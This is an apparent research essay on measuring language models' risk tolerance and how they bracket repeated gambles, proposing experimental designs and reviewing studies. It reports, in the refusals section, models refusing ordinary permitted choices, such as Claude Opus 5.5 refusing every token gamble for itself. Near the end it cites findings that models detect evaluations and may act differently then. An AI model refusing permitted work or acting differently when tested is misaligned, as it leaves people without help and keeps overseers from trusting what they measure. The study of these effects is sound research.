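Mikaelson and colleagues found such gambles by raising the stakes. Each gamble had an even chance of paying half its expected value or one and a half times that value, and the expected value ran from $10 to $10 million. The researchers spaced 41 sure amounts evenly from the low payoff to the high one and put each of them to the model 50 times. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed within 4% of the expected value throughout. The others became more cautious as the stakes rose:

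| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | Certainty equivalent at $10 million | The same, if two such choices add up and the model brackets broadly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | $7.6 million | about $8.6 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% | $8.5 million | about $9.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% | $8.5 million | about $9.2 million |
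| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% | $9.2 million | about $9.6 million |

The calculation in the last column assumes expected utility, separate coin tosses and a premium that stays at the same percentage when the stakes double. The measured premiums rise with the stakes, but doubling the stakes adds less than one percentage point.

To tell narrow from broad bracketing, the experimenter needs a sure amount between the values in the last two columns, which a narrow bracketer will take and a broad bracketer will turn down for the gamble. For Claude Sonnet 5, the gap is about $1 million, or four steps of the price list, and a sure $8 million falls inside it. A sure $9 million would work for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap is only one or two steps, so a slight change of wording could hide the difference.

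The premium's slow rise with the stakes also counts against constant absolute risk aversion, under which the bracket would make no difference to choices about these independent gambles. With constant absolute risk aversion, a premium of 5% at $10 would rise much faster, reaching about 48% at $1,000, close to the 50% maximum for these gambles. No single utility function with constant absolute risk aversion fits Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the bracket should affect their choices.

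The stakes prompt also includes the gamble's expected value. Keeping that line rules out the explanation that joint presentation helps the model by making the expected value easier to compute. The experimenter should remove the line about "a set of sure options" because it implies that there are other choices the model can't see.

Risk aversion also appears with smaller sums. In another part of their study, Mikaelson and colleagues varied the size and spread of plain dollar gambles, with expected values of no more than $200. GLM-5.2 valued an even chance of $400 or nothing at about $65. Kimi K3 valued it at about $137, and Llama 4 Maverick at about $123, although Llama had been nearly risk neutral in the stakes test. A risk premium measured with one prompt and one kind of gamble evidently doesn't carry over to another, so the experimenter has to measure it again with the prompt used in the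 test.

Realistic stories vary in how useful they are as test items. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote thirteen, and most models stayed close to risk neutral on nearly all of them. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk averse on six, most of all on a story about how many decisions an AI system may make without human review. That story is useless for testing bracketing because the model's stated reasons concerned oversight, not the spread of outcomes, and because permissions to act alone don't add up the way money does.

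### The pension fund as a repeated bet

The investment story is more promising, because it made GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as well as Opus 5, strongly risk averse. The model manages a teachers' pension fund and chooses between an investment with a guaranteed annual return and one that will return either 12% or 2% a year for a decade, with equal chances. The two rates average 7%, and a model counts as strongly risk averse if it accepts a guaranteed return below about 5.6%.

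The models are more cautious than that figure suggests. Returns compound, so a dollar grows to $3.11 in the good case and $1.22 in the bad one, or $2.16 on average. A certain return would have to be 8% a year to match that, so a manager who is risk neutral about the fund's final value should refuse even a certain 7.5%.

In two of the published replies, Opus 5 rejects the risky fund partly because the bet happens only once, much like Samuelson's colleague, who refused one bet but would have accepted a hundred. In one reply, it calculates that the risky fund is worth as much to a moderately cautious investor as a guaranteed 6.9% a year, but still chooses a guaranteed 5%.

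An experimenter can test whether the lack of repetition, the model's stated reason, influences its choice by adding repetitions. If the fund splits its money equally among ten managers who each face the same odds independently, the chance of ending the decade with less than a guaranteed 5.5% a year would provide falls from 50% to about 5%. If the stated reason matters, the model should now choose the risky option over some guaranteed returns that it used to prefer.

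A model might also accept because finance texts recommend diversification and the new prompt looks like an example of it. To check for this, a second version has all ten managers succeed or fail together, so splitting the money doesn't reduce the risk. A model that works out the total payoff should go back to the safe fund, while one that responds to the mention of ten managers will probably stay with the risky one.

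### Crossing the delivery with the payoff rule

The pension story shows whether repetition matters, but not whether a change comes from seeing the choices together or from adding their payoffs. To separate these two causes, the design below varies each independently. It is based on the human experiments, and its predictions are calculated, not taken from data.

The model faces two choices. In each, it can take a sure $8 million or a gamble with equal chances of $5 million and $15 million, and each gamble has its own coin toss. The experimenter delivers the choices in one of four ways:

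- in separate calls that don't describe the other choice;
- in separate calls that describe the other choice but don't ask for an answer to it;
- in one prompt that asks for both answers;
- in a running conversation, with the outcomes hidden until the end.

The prompt also states one of three payoff rules: only one named choice counts, a random draw picks the choice that counts, or both choices count and their payoffs are added. Each cell of the table lists, in order, the predicted answers of a narrow bracketer, a broad bracketer and a risk-neutral chooser.

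| Delivery | Only this choice counts | One drawn at random | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | Sure / sure / gamble | Sure / sure / gamble | Sure / depends on what it assumes / gamble |
| Separate calls, other choice described | Sure / sure / gamble | Sure / sure / gamble | Sure / gamble / gamble |
| One prompt | Sure / sure / gamble | Sure / sure / gamble | Sure / gamble / gamble |
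| Running conversation | Sure / sure / gamble | Sure / sure / gamble | Sure / gamble, at the latest in the second choice / gamble |

The narrow and broad bracketers in the table both have the utility function u(x) = −1/x, which gives one gamble a certainty equivalent of $7.5 million, close to Claude Sonnet 5's. The broad bracketer combines the two payoffs, so it values one sure amount plus one gamble the same as a certain $16.6 million, and two gambles the same as a certain $17.1 million. Two sure amounts total $16 million, so it gambles twice.

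With these amounts, a broad bracketer prefers to gamble in one choice regardless of whether it gambles or takes the sure amount in the other. This matters when the choices are made in separate calls, because the model answers each one without access to its answer in the other. With many other items, the best answer in one call would depend on a guess about the answer in the other.

A risk-neutral chooser gambles in all twelve cells. If a model gambles in the cells where only one choice counts, the test should stop, because the model's choices in the last column can't show whether it brackets narrowly or broadly.

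For a risk-averse model, the comparison between columns is the most informative. If moving from separate calls to one prompt raises the share of gambles from 10% to 40% under every payoff rule, the increase is an effect of presentation, not of adding payoffs. If the share instead rises to 40% under the first two rules and to 90% when the payoffs add up, combining payoffs is the natural explanation for the extra 50 points. The prediction in the middle column assumes expected utility. A model that weights probabilities unevenly might change its answers there too, which is a reason to include the rule under which only one named choice counts.

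The word "added" might itself encourage a model to gamble, perhaps by making it feel richer. Changing the coins tests for this. The table gives the value to the same broad bracketer of each pair of answers, as a certain total in millions of dollars, when both choices appear in one prompt and both count:

| Answers | Separate tosses | One toss, both win together | One toss, one wins when the other loses |
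|---|---|---|---|
| Two sure amounts | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| One of each | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Two gambles | 17.1 | 15.0 | 20.0 |

This broad bracketer takes two gambles when they depend on separate tosses, one when they win together, and two when they win on opposite sides. There is no reason to expect that pattern from a model that merely becomes bolder when payoffs add up. A narrow bracketer never gambles here, so in the last column it gets a guaranteed $16 million when it could have had a guaranteed $20 million. The prediction for that column is also the most robust, because it holds for anyone who prefers more money.

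All the other predictions depend on the assumed utility function. One further prompt, based on Rabin and Weizsäcker's combined display, reduces this dependence. The experimenter offers the totals as a single choice between a certain $16 million and a gamble that pays $10 million, $20 million or $30 million with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If a model prefers this gamble but takes both sure amounts when the same payoffs appear as two choices, it isn't bracketing broadly, whatever its utility function. Because the experimenter has already added the payoffs in the combined prompt, the result would not show why the model failed to combine them itself.

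Varying the number of choices provides another test. For the broad bracketer with this utility function, the certainty equivalent of each gamble is $7.5 million with one choice, about $8.5 million with two and about $9.7 million with ten. A model that combines payoffs should therefore gamble more readily as the number of choices grows, but only when the payoffs are cumulative.

These tests depend on the model understanding the payment rule, because the payment is only described in the prompt and never made. To check this, the experimenter should ask the model what the total would be if, for example, the first gamble won and the second lost. The question should go in a separate call, since asking it before the choice would prompt the model to add the payoffs.

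### Repetitions, option order and refusals

The published studies differ in how often they repeat a prompt. Bini and colleagues used 100 repetitions, Mikaelson and colleagues used 50, and Ge and colleagues used 10 after finding that using 50 made little difference. Repetition matters most when a model is nearly indifferent between the options. For example, with the certain return at 5%, Opus 5 chose the safe pension fund in one published reply and the risky one in another.

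For models that switch abruptly, a hundred replies to the same prompt may provide no more information than one. Collecting five replies to each of ten wordings takes the same number of calls as collecting fifty replies to one wording, and it also tests whether the result holds when the prompt is rephrased. This test is particularly important for Opus 5. On the token gamble, its shift between joint and separate presentation was nearly 15% of the expected value, about as large as its entire premium at $10 million.

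Option order needs more care with two choices than with one. If the sure amount is option B both times, a model that tends to answer B looks like a narrow bracketer. If the sure amount is first in one choice and second in the other, that model will tend to pick one gamble and one sure amount, and the experimenter can recognise the tendency because the picks reverse when the positions are swapped. The order of the two choices should also vary, because the first answer may influence the second when both are in one prompt or conversation. Collecting fifty replies for every cell of the design in each option order takes 1,200 replies per model, before any change of coins or amounts.

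Refusals can look like a change in risk attitude. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their analysis, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused in about 18,000 calls each. Opus 5.5 refused every time it had to choose tokens for itself, and up to a third of the time on gambles with no story. On the story about AI decisions without human review, it refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The provider's safety filter gave no reasons for the refusals. Payne similarly left out Gemini 2.5 Pro because it often declined to decide in military scenarios.

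Suppose a model would take the sure amount in 60 of 100 replies under every payoff rule, but under one rule a filter blocks half of those 60. The sure amount then accounts for 30 of the remaining 70 replies, so its share drops from 60% to 43%. The model appears bolder under that rule although its choices have not changed. The experimenter should report refusals for each cell and recalculate the result twice, counting every refusal first as a sure amount and then as a gamble. If the difference between payoff rules disappears in either calculation, the test has not shown that the model combined payoffs.

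## What human results say about a model's measured risk tolerance

The experiments on people show how to test for bracketing, but not what a model will do. Most people bracketed narrowly, but inferring from this that a model with a low certainty equivalent does too requires four assumptions that can each fail independently: that a described payment works like a real one, that separate calls resemble separate screens, that a hundred replies resemble a hundred people, and that the model isn't repeating what it has read about such experiments.

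### Payments that are only described

Random payment works with people because a false or careless answer may cost them money they want. An experimenter can only tell a model that its answer will be paid out, and it isn't clear that the model loses anything by answering carelessly.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. Their choices were very consistent, and rankings fitted to them predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if the entry won. Language models that judged the entries without seeing the prize preferred the one written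 for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which could be chance. Entries written when the models were simply urged to do well won 76.8% of the time, so the judges could recognise better work.

A model can rank outcomes consistently without trying harder to get the ones it ranks higher. If the same is true of payments described in a prompt, announcing them doesn't give the model a reason to answer more carefully. Choosing between gambles differs from writing an essay, though, because the payoffs are part of the question.

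Models' risky choices do change when the consequences are described. Mikaelson and colleagues kept the 20-token gamble but told the models what their final token count would determine. For an AI recipient, it determined either the number of extra GPU cores (processors that AI systems run on) or how strongly the AI's future responses would be steered towards helpful behaviour. For a person, each token was worth $10. They report that eight of the nine models responded. Of the 42 comparisons that passed their quality checks, 20 showed a reliable shift, and 18 of those shifts were towards the sure amount.

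Seven is a safer count of the models that responded than eight, because Qwen3-8B's results with consequences for AIs gave no valid certainty equivalents. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond. The table shows results in tokens for the seven models and GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column is calculated from the published shifts.

| Model | Own tokens, no consequence | A person's tokens, no consequence | A person's tokens, worth $10 each |
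|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | about 7.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | about 8.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | about 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | about 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | about 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | about 9.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | about 9.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | no reliable shift |

For Opus 5, Kimi and GLM, nearly all of the caution comes from deciding for a person, and the money adds little or nothing. Gemini responds to both.

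People also tend to take less risk when the stakes are real, but this resemblance doesn't show that the models believed the payoffs were real, and Mikaelson and colleagues take no position on whether they did. Another possible explanation is that the first few extra processors help a system more than the next few. The prompt gave no exchange rate between tokens and processors, and a model that reasons this way will value the gamble less even if it regards the exercise as fiction. The kind of consequence also mattered, since models were more cautious about steering than about GPU cores in all six comparisons where the two could be told apart.

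The phrase "final number of tokens" might also suggest a total built up over several rounds. A risk-averse model that read it this way and bracketed broadly would normally gamble more, but most of the reliable shifts were toward gambling less.

### Isolation imposed by the experimenter

Under random payment, people isolate choices that they could have combined. The students who saw Brown and Healy's rows on separate screens knew that there were other rows. A model that receives one row per call can't combine rows, so its answers don't show whether it would isolate them if it had the choice.

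In one respect, separate calls give a cleaner measurement than most experiments on people can, because the experimenter can ask the same model about each row as if it were the only question. However, a model in use can often see its earlier decisions. An agent that manages a budget, for example, keeps them in its context or notes.

The payment rule made no detectable difference to the students who saw the rows on separate screens, but the same may not hold for a model in a running conversation. The students may have treated each row in isolation because recalling and combining the earlier rows takes effort. A model has the exact text of those rows in its context, so it needs much less effort to do this.

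### A hundred replies from one model

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) treat each session with a model as comparable to a participant in an experiment, which is a common way to analyse such data. However, replies to the same prompt differ because the model draws its words at random, whereas human participants differ in their preferences and in how they bracket.

Buchanan and Foster give the formula for a model that answers at once with a single letter. If the model's internal scores for the two options are u₁ and u₂, the probability of the first is

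e^(u₁/τ) / (e^(u₁/τ) + e^(u₂/τ)),

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose a model takes the sure amount in 60% of replies at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 it would do so in 69% of replies, because halving τ squares the odds, from 1.5 to 2.25. The scores haven't changed, so it would be a mistake to say that 9% of a population had become more cautious. The certainty equivalent survives this change, since odds of one to one stay the same at any temperature. When a model reasons before it answers, the temperature also affects the reasoning, and the formula no longer describes the whole process.

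Collecting more replies therefore makes the estimate for one model and one prompt more precise, but provides no information about other models. Proportions of human subjects also don't translate directly into proportions of replies. Baillon and colleagues' first experiment suggested that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects combined their bets, but that is no reason to expect half of a model's replies to do so. Comparing different models is closer to comparing different people, although nine models is a small sample and their training texts probably overlap.

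Asking a model to play different people doesn't produce a realistic population. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education, income and city of survey respondents in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, then asked the models the same lottery questions those people had answered. Both models were more risk averse than the real respondents, and the gap was larger in Chinese than in English, even for Hong Kong and Nanjing. The sample prompt told the models to compare the expected income with "the potential risks", which may have made them more cautious. Both models are also old now.

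A model's attitude to risk is also easier to change than a person's. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have several preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. A measured risk tolerance therefore applies only to the version tested, and the developer may change it in the next.

### The case for applying human results to models

The best argument for applying the human results to language models is that the models learn from text in which people make choices and explain them. If models pick up other human habits this way, they may also pick up the habit of considering one gamble at a time.

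In some tests, models respond to risk much as people do. Three of the four largest models that Bini and colleagues tested chose the sure option for gains and the risky option for losses, as people do. The frontier models in the dollar test became more cautious as the stakes rose, as did people in Holt and Laury's experiment with real money. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing this pattern from their training data. The list format also changes the answers of some people and some models. Several models are more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves, as if they had learned that people dislike risk.

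Yechiam and Tarabeih show how readily a model can copy a reported choice. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and reported that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of one or the other. They took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency people preferred, but this tendency weakened when taking it meant giving up half the expected value.

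In a second study, the prompt reported only that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the two were worth the same. The models still favoured Tenits, copying a preference that the reported choices didn't reveal.

The researchers also gave the models abstracts of three reviews in which people weighed losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The stronger the reported loss aversion, the more loss averse the model was afterwards, even though the text described loss aversion as a bias. However, the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided. This makes the result less striking, because a model that follows this instruction has little to go on except the reported bias.

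If copying is this easy, human results may be the best available guess about a model that nobody has tested.

### The case against

Yechiam and Tarabeih put the human results in the prompt, so their experiments show how a model responds to a report it is given. This is weak evidence about what the model learned from millions of texts in training. The experiments also suggest that the model's bias, unlike a stable trait, can change with the next report.

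Training on the bracketing literature could also push a model toward either narrow or broad bracketing. Texts that describe the pair of choices with the dominated combination usually give the typical human answer and explain why it is a mistake. A model may have learned the answer, the explanation or both. Either would reflect training on a famous problem rather than a general habit of ignoring totals. Testing the model with new amounts and a new story would help to distinguish between these.

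Narrow bracketing may also have different causes in people and models. People often don't think to combine two choices, and in Zhang's theory narrow bracketing saves effort. A model can write out all four totals of a two-choice problem in a few lines. It might still ignore the totals, for example because the prompt never said that the payoffs add up, but then the explanation from human psychology wouldn't apply.

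Many current models compute the expected value and act on it, which is the largest obstacle to applying human results to them. Mikaelson and colleagues compared older and newer members of seven model families on 21 tasks with various stories and payoffs. The story shifted the certainty equivalent in 13 tasks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 10 for GPT-4o. For their successors, it shifted the certainty equivalent in at most one task, the pension fund. Among the replies that followed expected value, 35% of GPT-4o's and 93% of GPT-5.6's never engaged with the story. We can learn little about such a model from results on risk-averse people, and as long as it stays risk neutral, whether it brackets narrowly or broadly has no effect on its choices.

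Claude Opus 5 and the larger dollar gambles are exceptions, because bracketing could affect the choices in those cases. But when Opus 5 explained its caution in the published replies, it mentioned duties to pensioners and the value of human oversight, whereas Samuelson's colleague turned down a coin toss because he would feel the loss more than the gain. Two choosers can refuse similar gambles for such different reasons that seeing the totals would change only one chooser's mind.

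I think the case against using human results to predict a model's behavior is stronger. The logic of the tests applies to any chooser because it rests on arithmetic, but the proportions found in people don't carry over to models. About three-quarters of Ellis and Freeman's subjects bracketed narrowly, but that doesn't make it 75% likely that Opus 5 does.

### A hundred choices between 9 tokens and a gamble

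Suppose a model takes a sure 9 tokens over a 50% chance of 20, and it faces this choice 100 times, with a separate coin toss each time. It ends up with 900 tokens. If it gambled every time, it would get 1,000 on average. A single gamble has a standard deviation of 10 tokens, so 100 independent gambles have one of

10 × √100 = 100.

The sure 900 is therefore one standard deviation below the average, and the gambles would fall short of it about 16% of the time. (This uses the normal approximation. The exact chance of getting less than 900 is 13.6%, with another 4.8% for exactly 900.)

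Some current models choose this way. When a person's money was at stake, Opus 5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had certainty equivalents below 9 tokens, so they would usually take a sure $90 over an even chance of $200 or nothing. Someone who delegated 100 such choices to one of them would get about $9,000, whereas taking every gamble would yield $10,000 on average.

This might be what the person wants, but we can't tell from the single choices. Both choosers below take the sure 9 when offered a single gamble. The second has constant absolute risk aversion, with a = 0.022.

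| Chooser | Certainty equivalent of one gamble | Certainty equivalent of 100 gambles together | Choice between a sure 900 and all 100 gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| u(x) = √x | 5 | about 997 | The gambles |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | 8.9 | about 891 | The sure 900 |

The chooser that looks much more cautious on one gamble accepts the total risk, while the one that looks almost risk neutral refuses it. A price list given in separate calls would therefore rank the two choosers' risk tolerance in the wrong order for anyone who cares about the total risk.

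The 100 choices may also belong to 100 different users, in which case nobody receives the total of 900 or 1,000. Each user gets either 9 tokens or an even chance of 20 or nothing, and only the developer or a regulator looks at the sum. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whether an artificial agent should take the perspective of the individual it acts for or that of someone responsible for all such agents. In *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (LSE, 2021), she points out that these perspectives can lead to different choices whenever there is risk, even if the agents' choices don't affect one another.

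Copying people's attitudes to risk doesn't settle which perspective is right, because people tend to treat small and large gambles inconsistently. According to the abstract of Thoma's talk at the Global Priorities Institute, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, this inconsistency violates expected utility theory, but the theory doesn't determine which of the two attitudes should change.

### From stated choices to later behaviour

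Even a good measurement of hypothetical choices may not predict what a model does when it has a task to carry out. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with five frontier models. Each model compared 72 possible recipients of donations in pairs and, in a separate request, ranked 36 of them. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The researchers then looked for the same preferences in new conversations:

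| Later behaviour | Relation to the stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Very strong in all five models (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98) |
| Refusing to give such advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five models |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Slightly more accurate for preferred recipients in two models, the opposite in one, no relation in two |
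| Longer tasks with tools, including computer-security challenges | No significant effect in any model |

The advice is close to the original question, so the strong correlation isn't surprising. The link weakened as the tasks became less like stating a preference. In the reading task, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients. The longer tasks covered only ten recipients per model, with five runs of each task, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task did depend on who would receive the resulting donation.

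None of these preferences concerned risk. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their lottery results may not predict riskier conduct, such as violating safety rules, and leave that question to later research. In a somewhat closer study, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used them to predict the last round of several economic games. The predictions were off most consistently for the model's own monetary payoff. A failure to plan ahead can't explain this, because no decisions followed the last round.

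Comparing the lottery score with a task in which the risk builds up would be more informative about bracketing. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) adapts one such task, the balloon task, for language models. Each pump adds the same small amount to a temporary bank, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the whole bank is lost. A model that weighs only the next small gain against a small chance of bursting may keep pumping for too long, because it leaves out the amount already in the bank.

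Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In a 2025 paper, Needham and colleagues found that language models often detect when they are being evaluated. Mikaelson and colleagues cite this finding and warn that answers to hypothetical questions may be especially unreliable in that case. Slama and colleagues mention the same problem but can't say how it would have affected their results.

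It is just as unclear which way recognising an experiment would shift a model's measured risk tolerance. A prompt that opens with "YOU are playing a choice game" is easy to recognise as an experiment. One model might calculate the expected value and look risk neutral, while another might treat the prompt as a safety test and choose the cautious option. Human subjects also know that they are in an experiment, but their choices affect how much money they take home.

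### What to report with a risk-tolerance score

A certainty equivalent is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions under which it was measured. The table lists the most important conditions and shows what they were for Claude Sonnet 5's premium of 24%, the highest in Mikaelson and colleagues' dollar test.

| Condition | What to state | Claude Sonnet 5 at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Separate calls, one prompt or a running conversation, and the order of the rows if the model sees several | One sure amount per prompt, but the wording mentions a set of them |
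| Payoff rule | Whether one answer, a random answer or all answers count | None stated |
| Range of the list | Lowest and highest sure amounts and the step between them | $5 million to $15 million in steps of $250,000 |
| Stakes | Payoffs, probabilities, recipient and any stated consequence | Even chance of $5 million or $15 million, hypothetical, for the model itself |
| Reasoning | Whether hidden reasoning was on, and whether the prompt asked for an explanation | Provider's default, with a written explanation before the answer |

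Readers need to know the payoffs even when the score is a percentage, because the payoffs limit how large the premium can be. The limit is 50% for the gambles in the dollar test and 100% for the token gamble. Sonnet 5's 24% premium in the dollar test was nearly half of the maximum, while the similar 22% premium that Kimi K3 showed when it chose tokens for a person was less than a quarter. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore divide the premium by the spread when they compare gambles of different shapes.

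Anyone who plans to let a model make many similar choices should also measure its risk tolerance for their combined outcome. The experimenter can describe the combined outcome of 100 gambles as a single option, ask the model to choose between it and increasing guaranteed totals, and report the resulting certainty equivalent next to the one for a single gamble.
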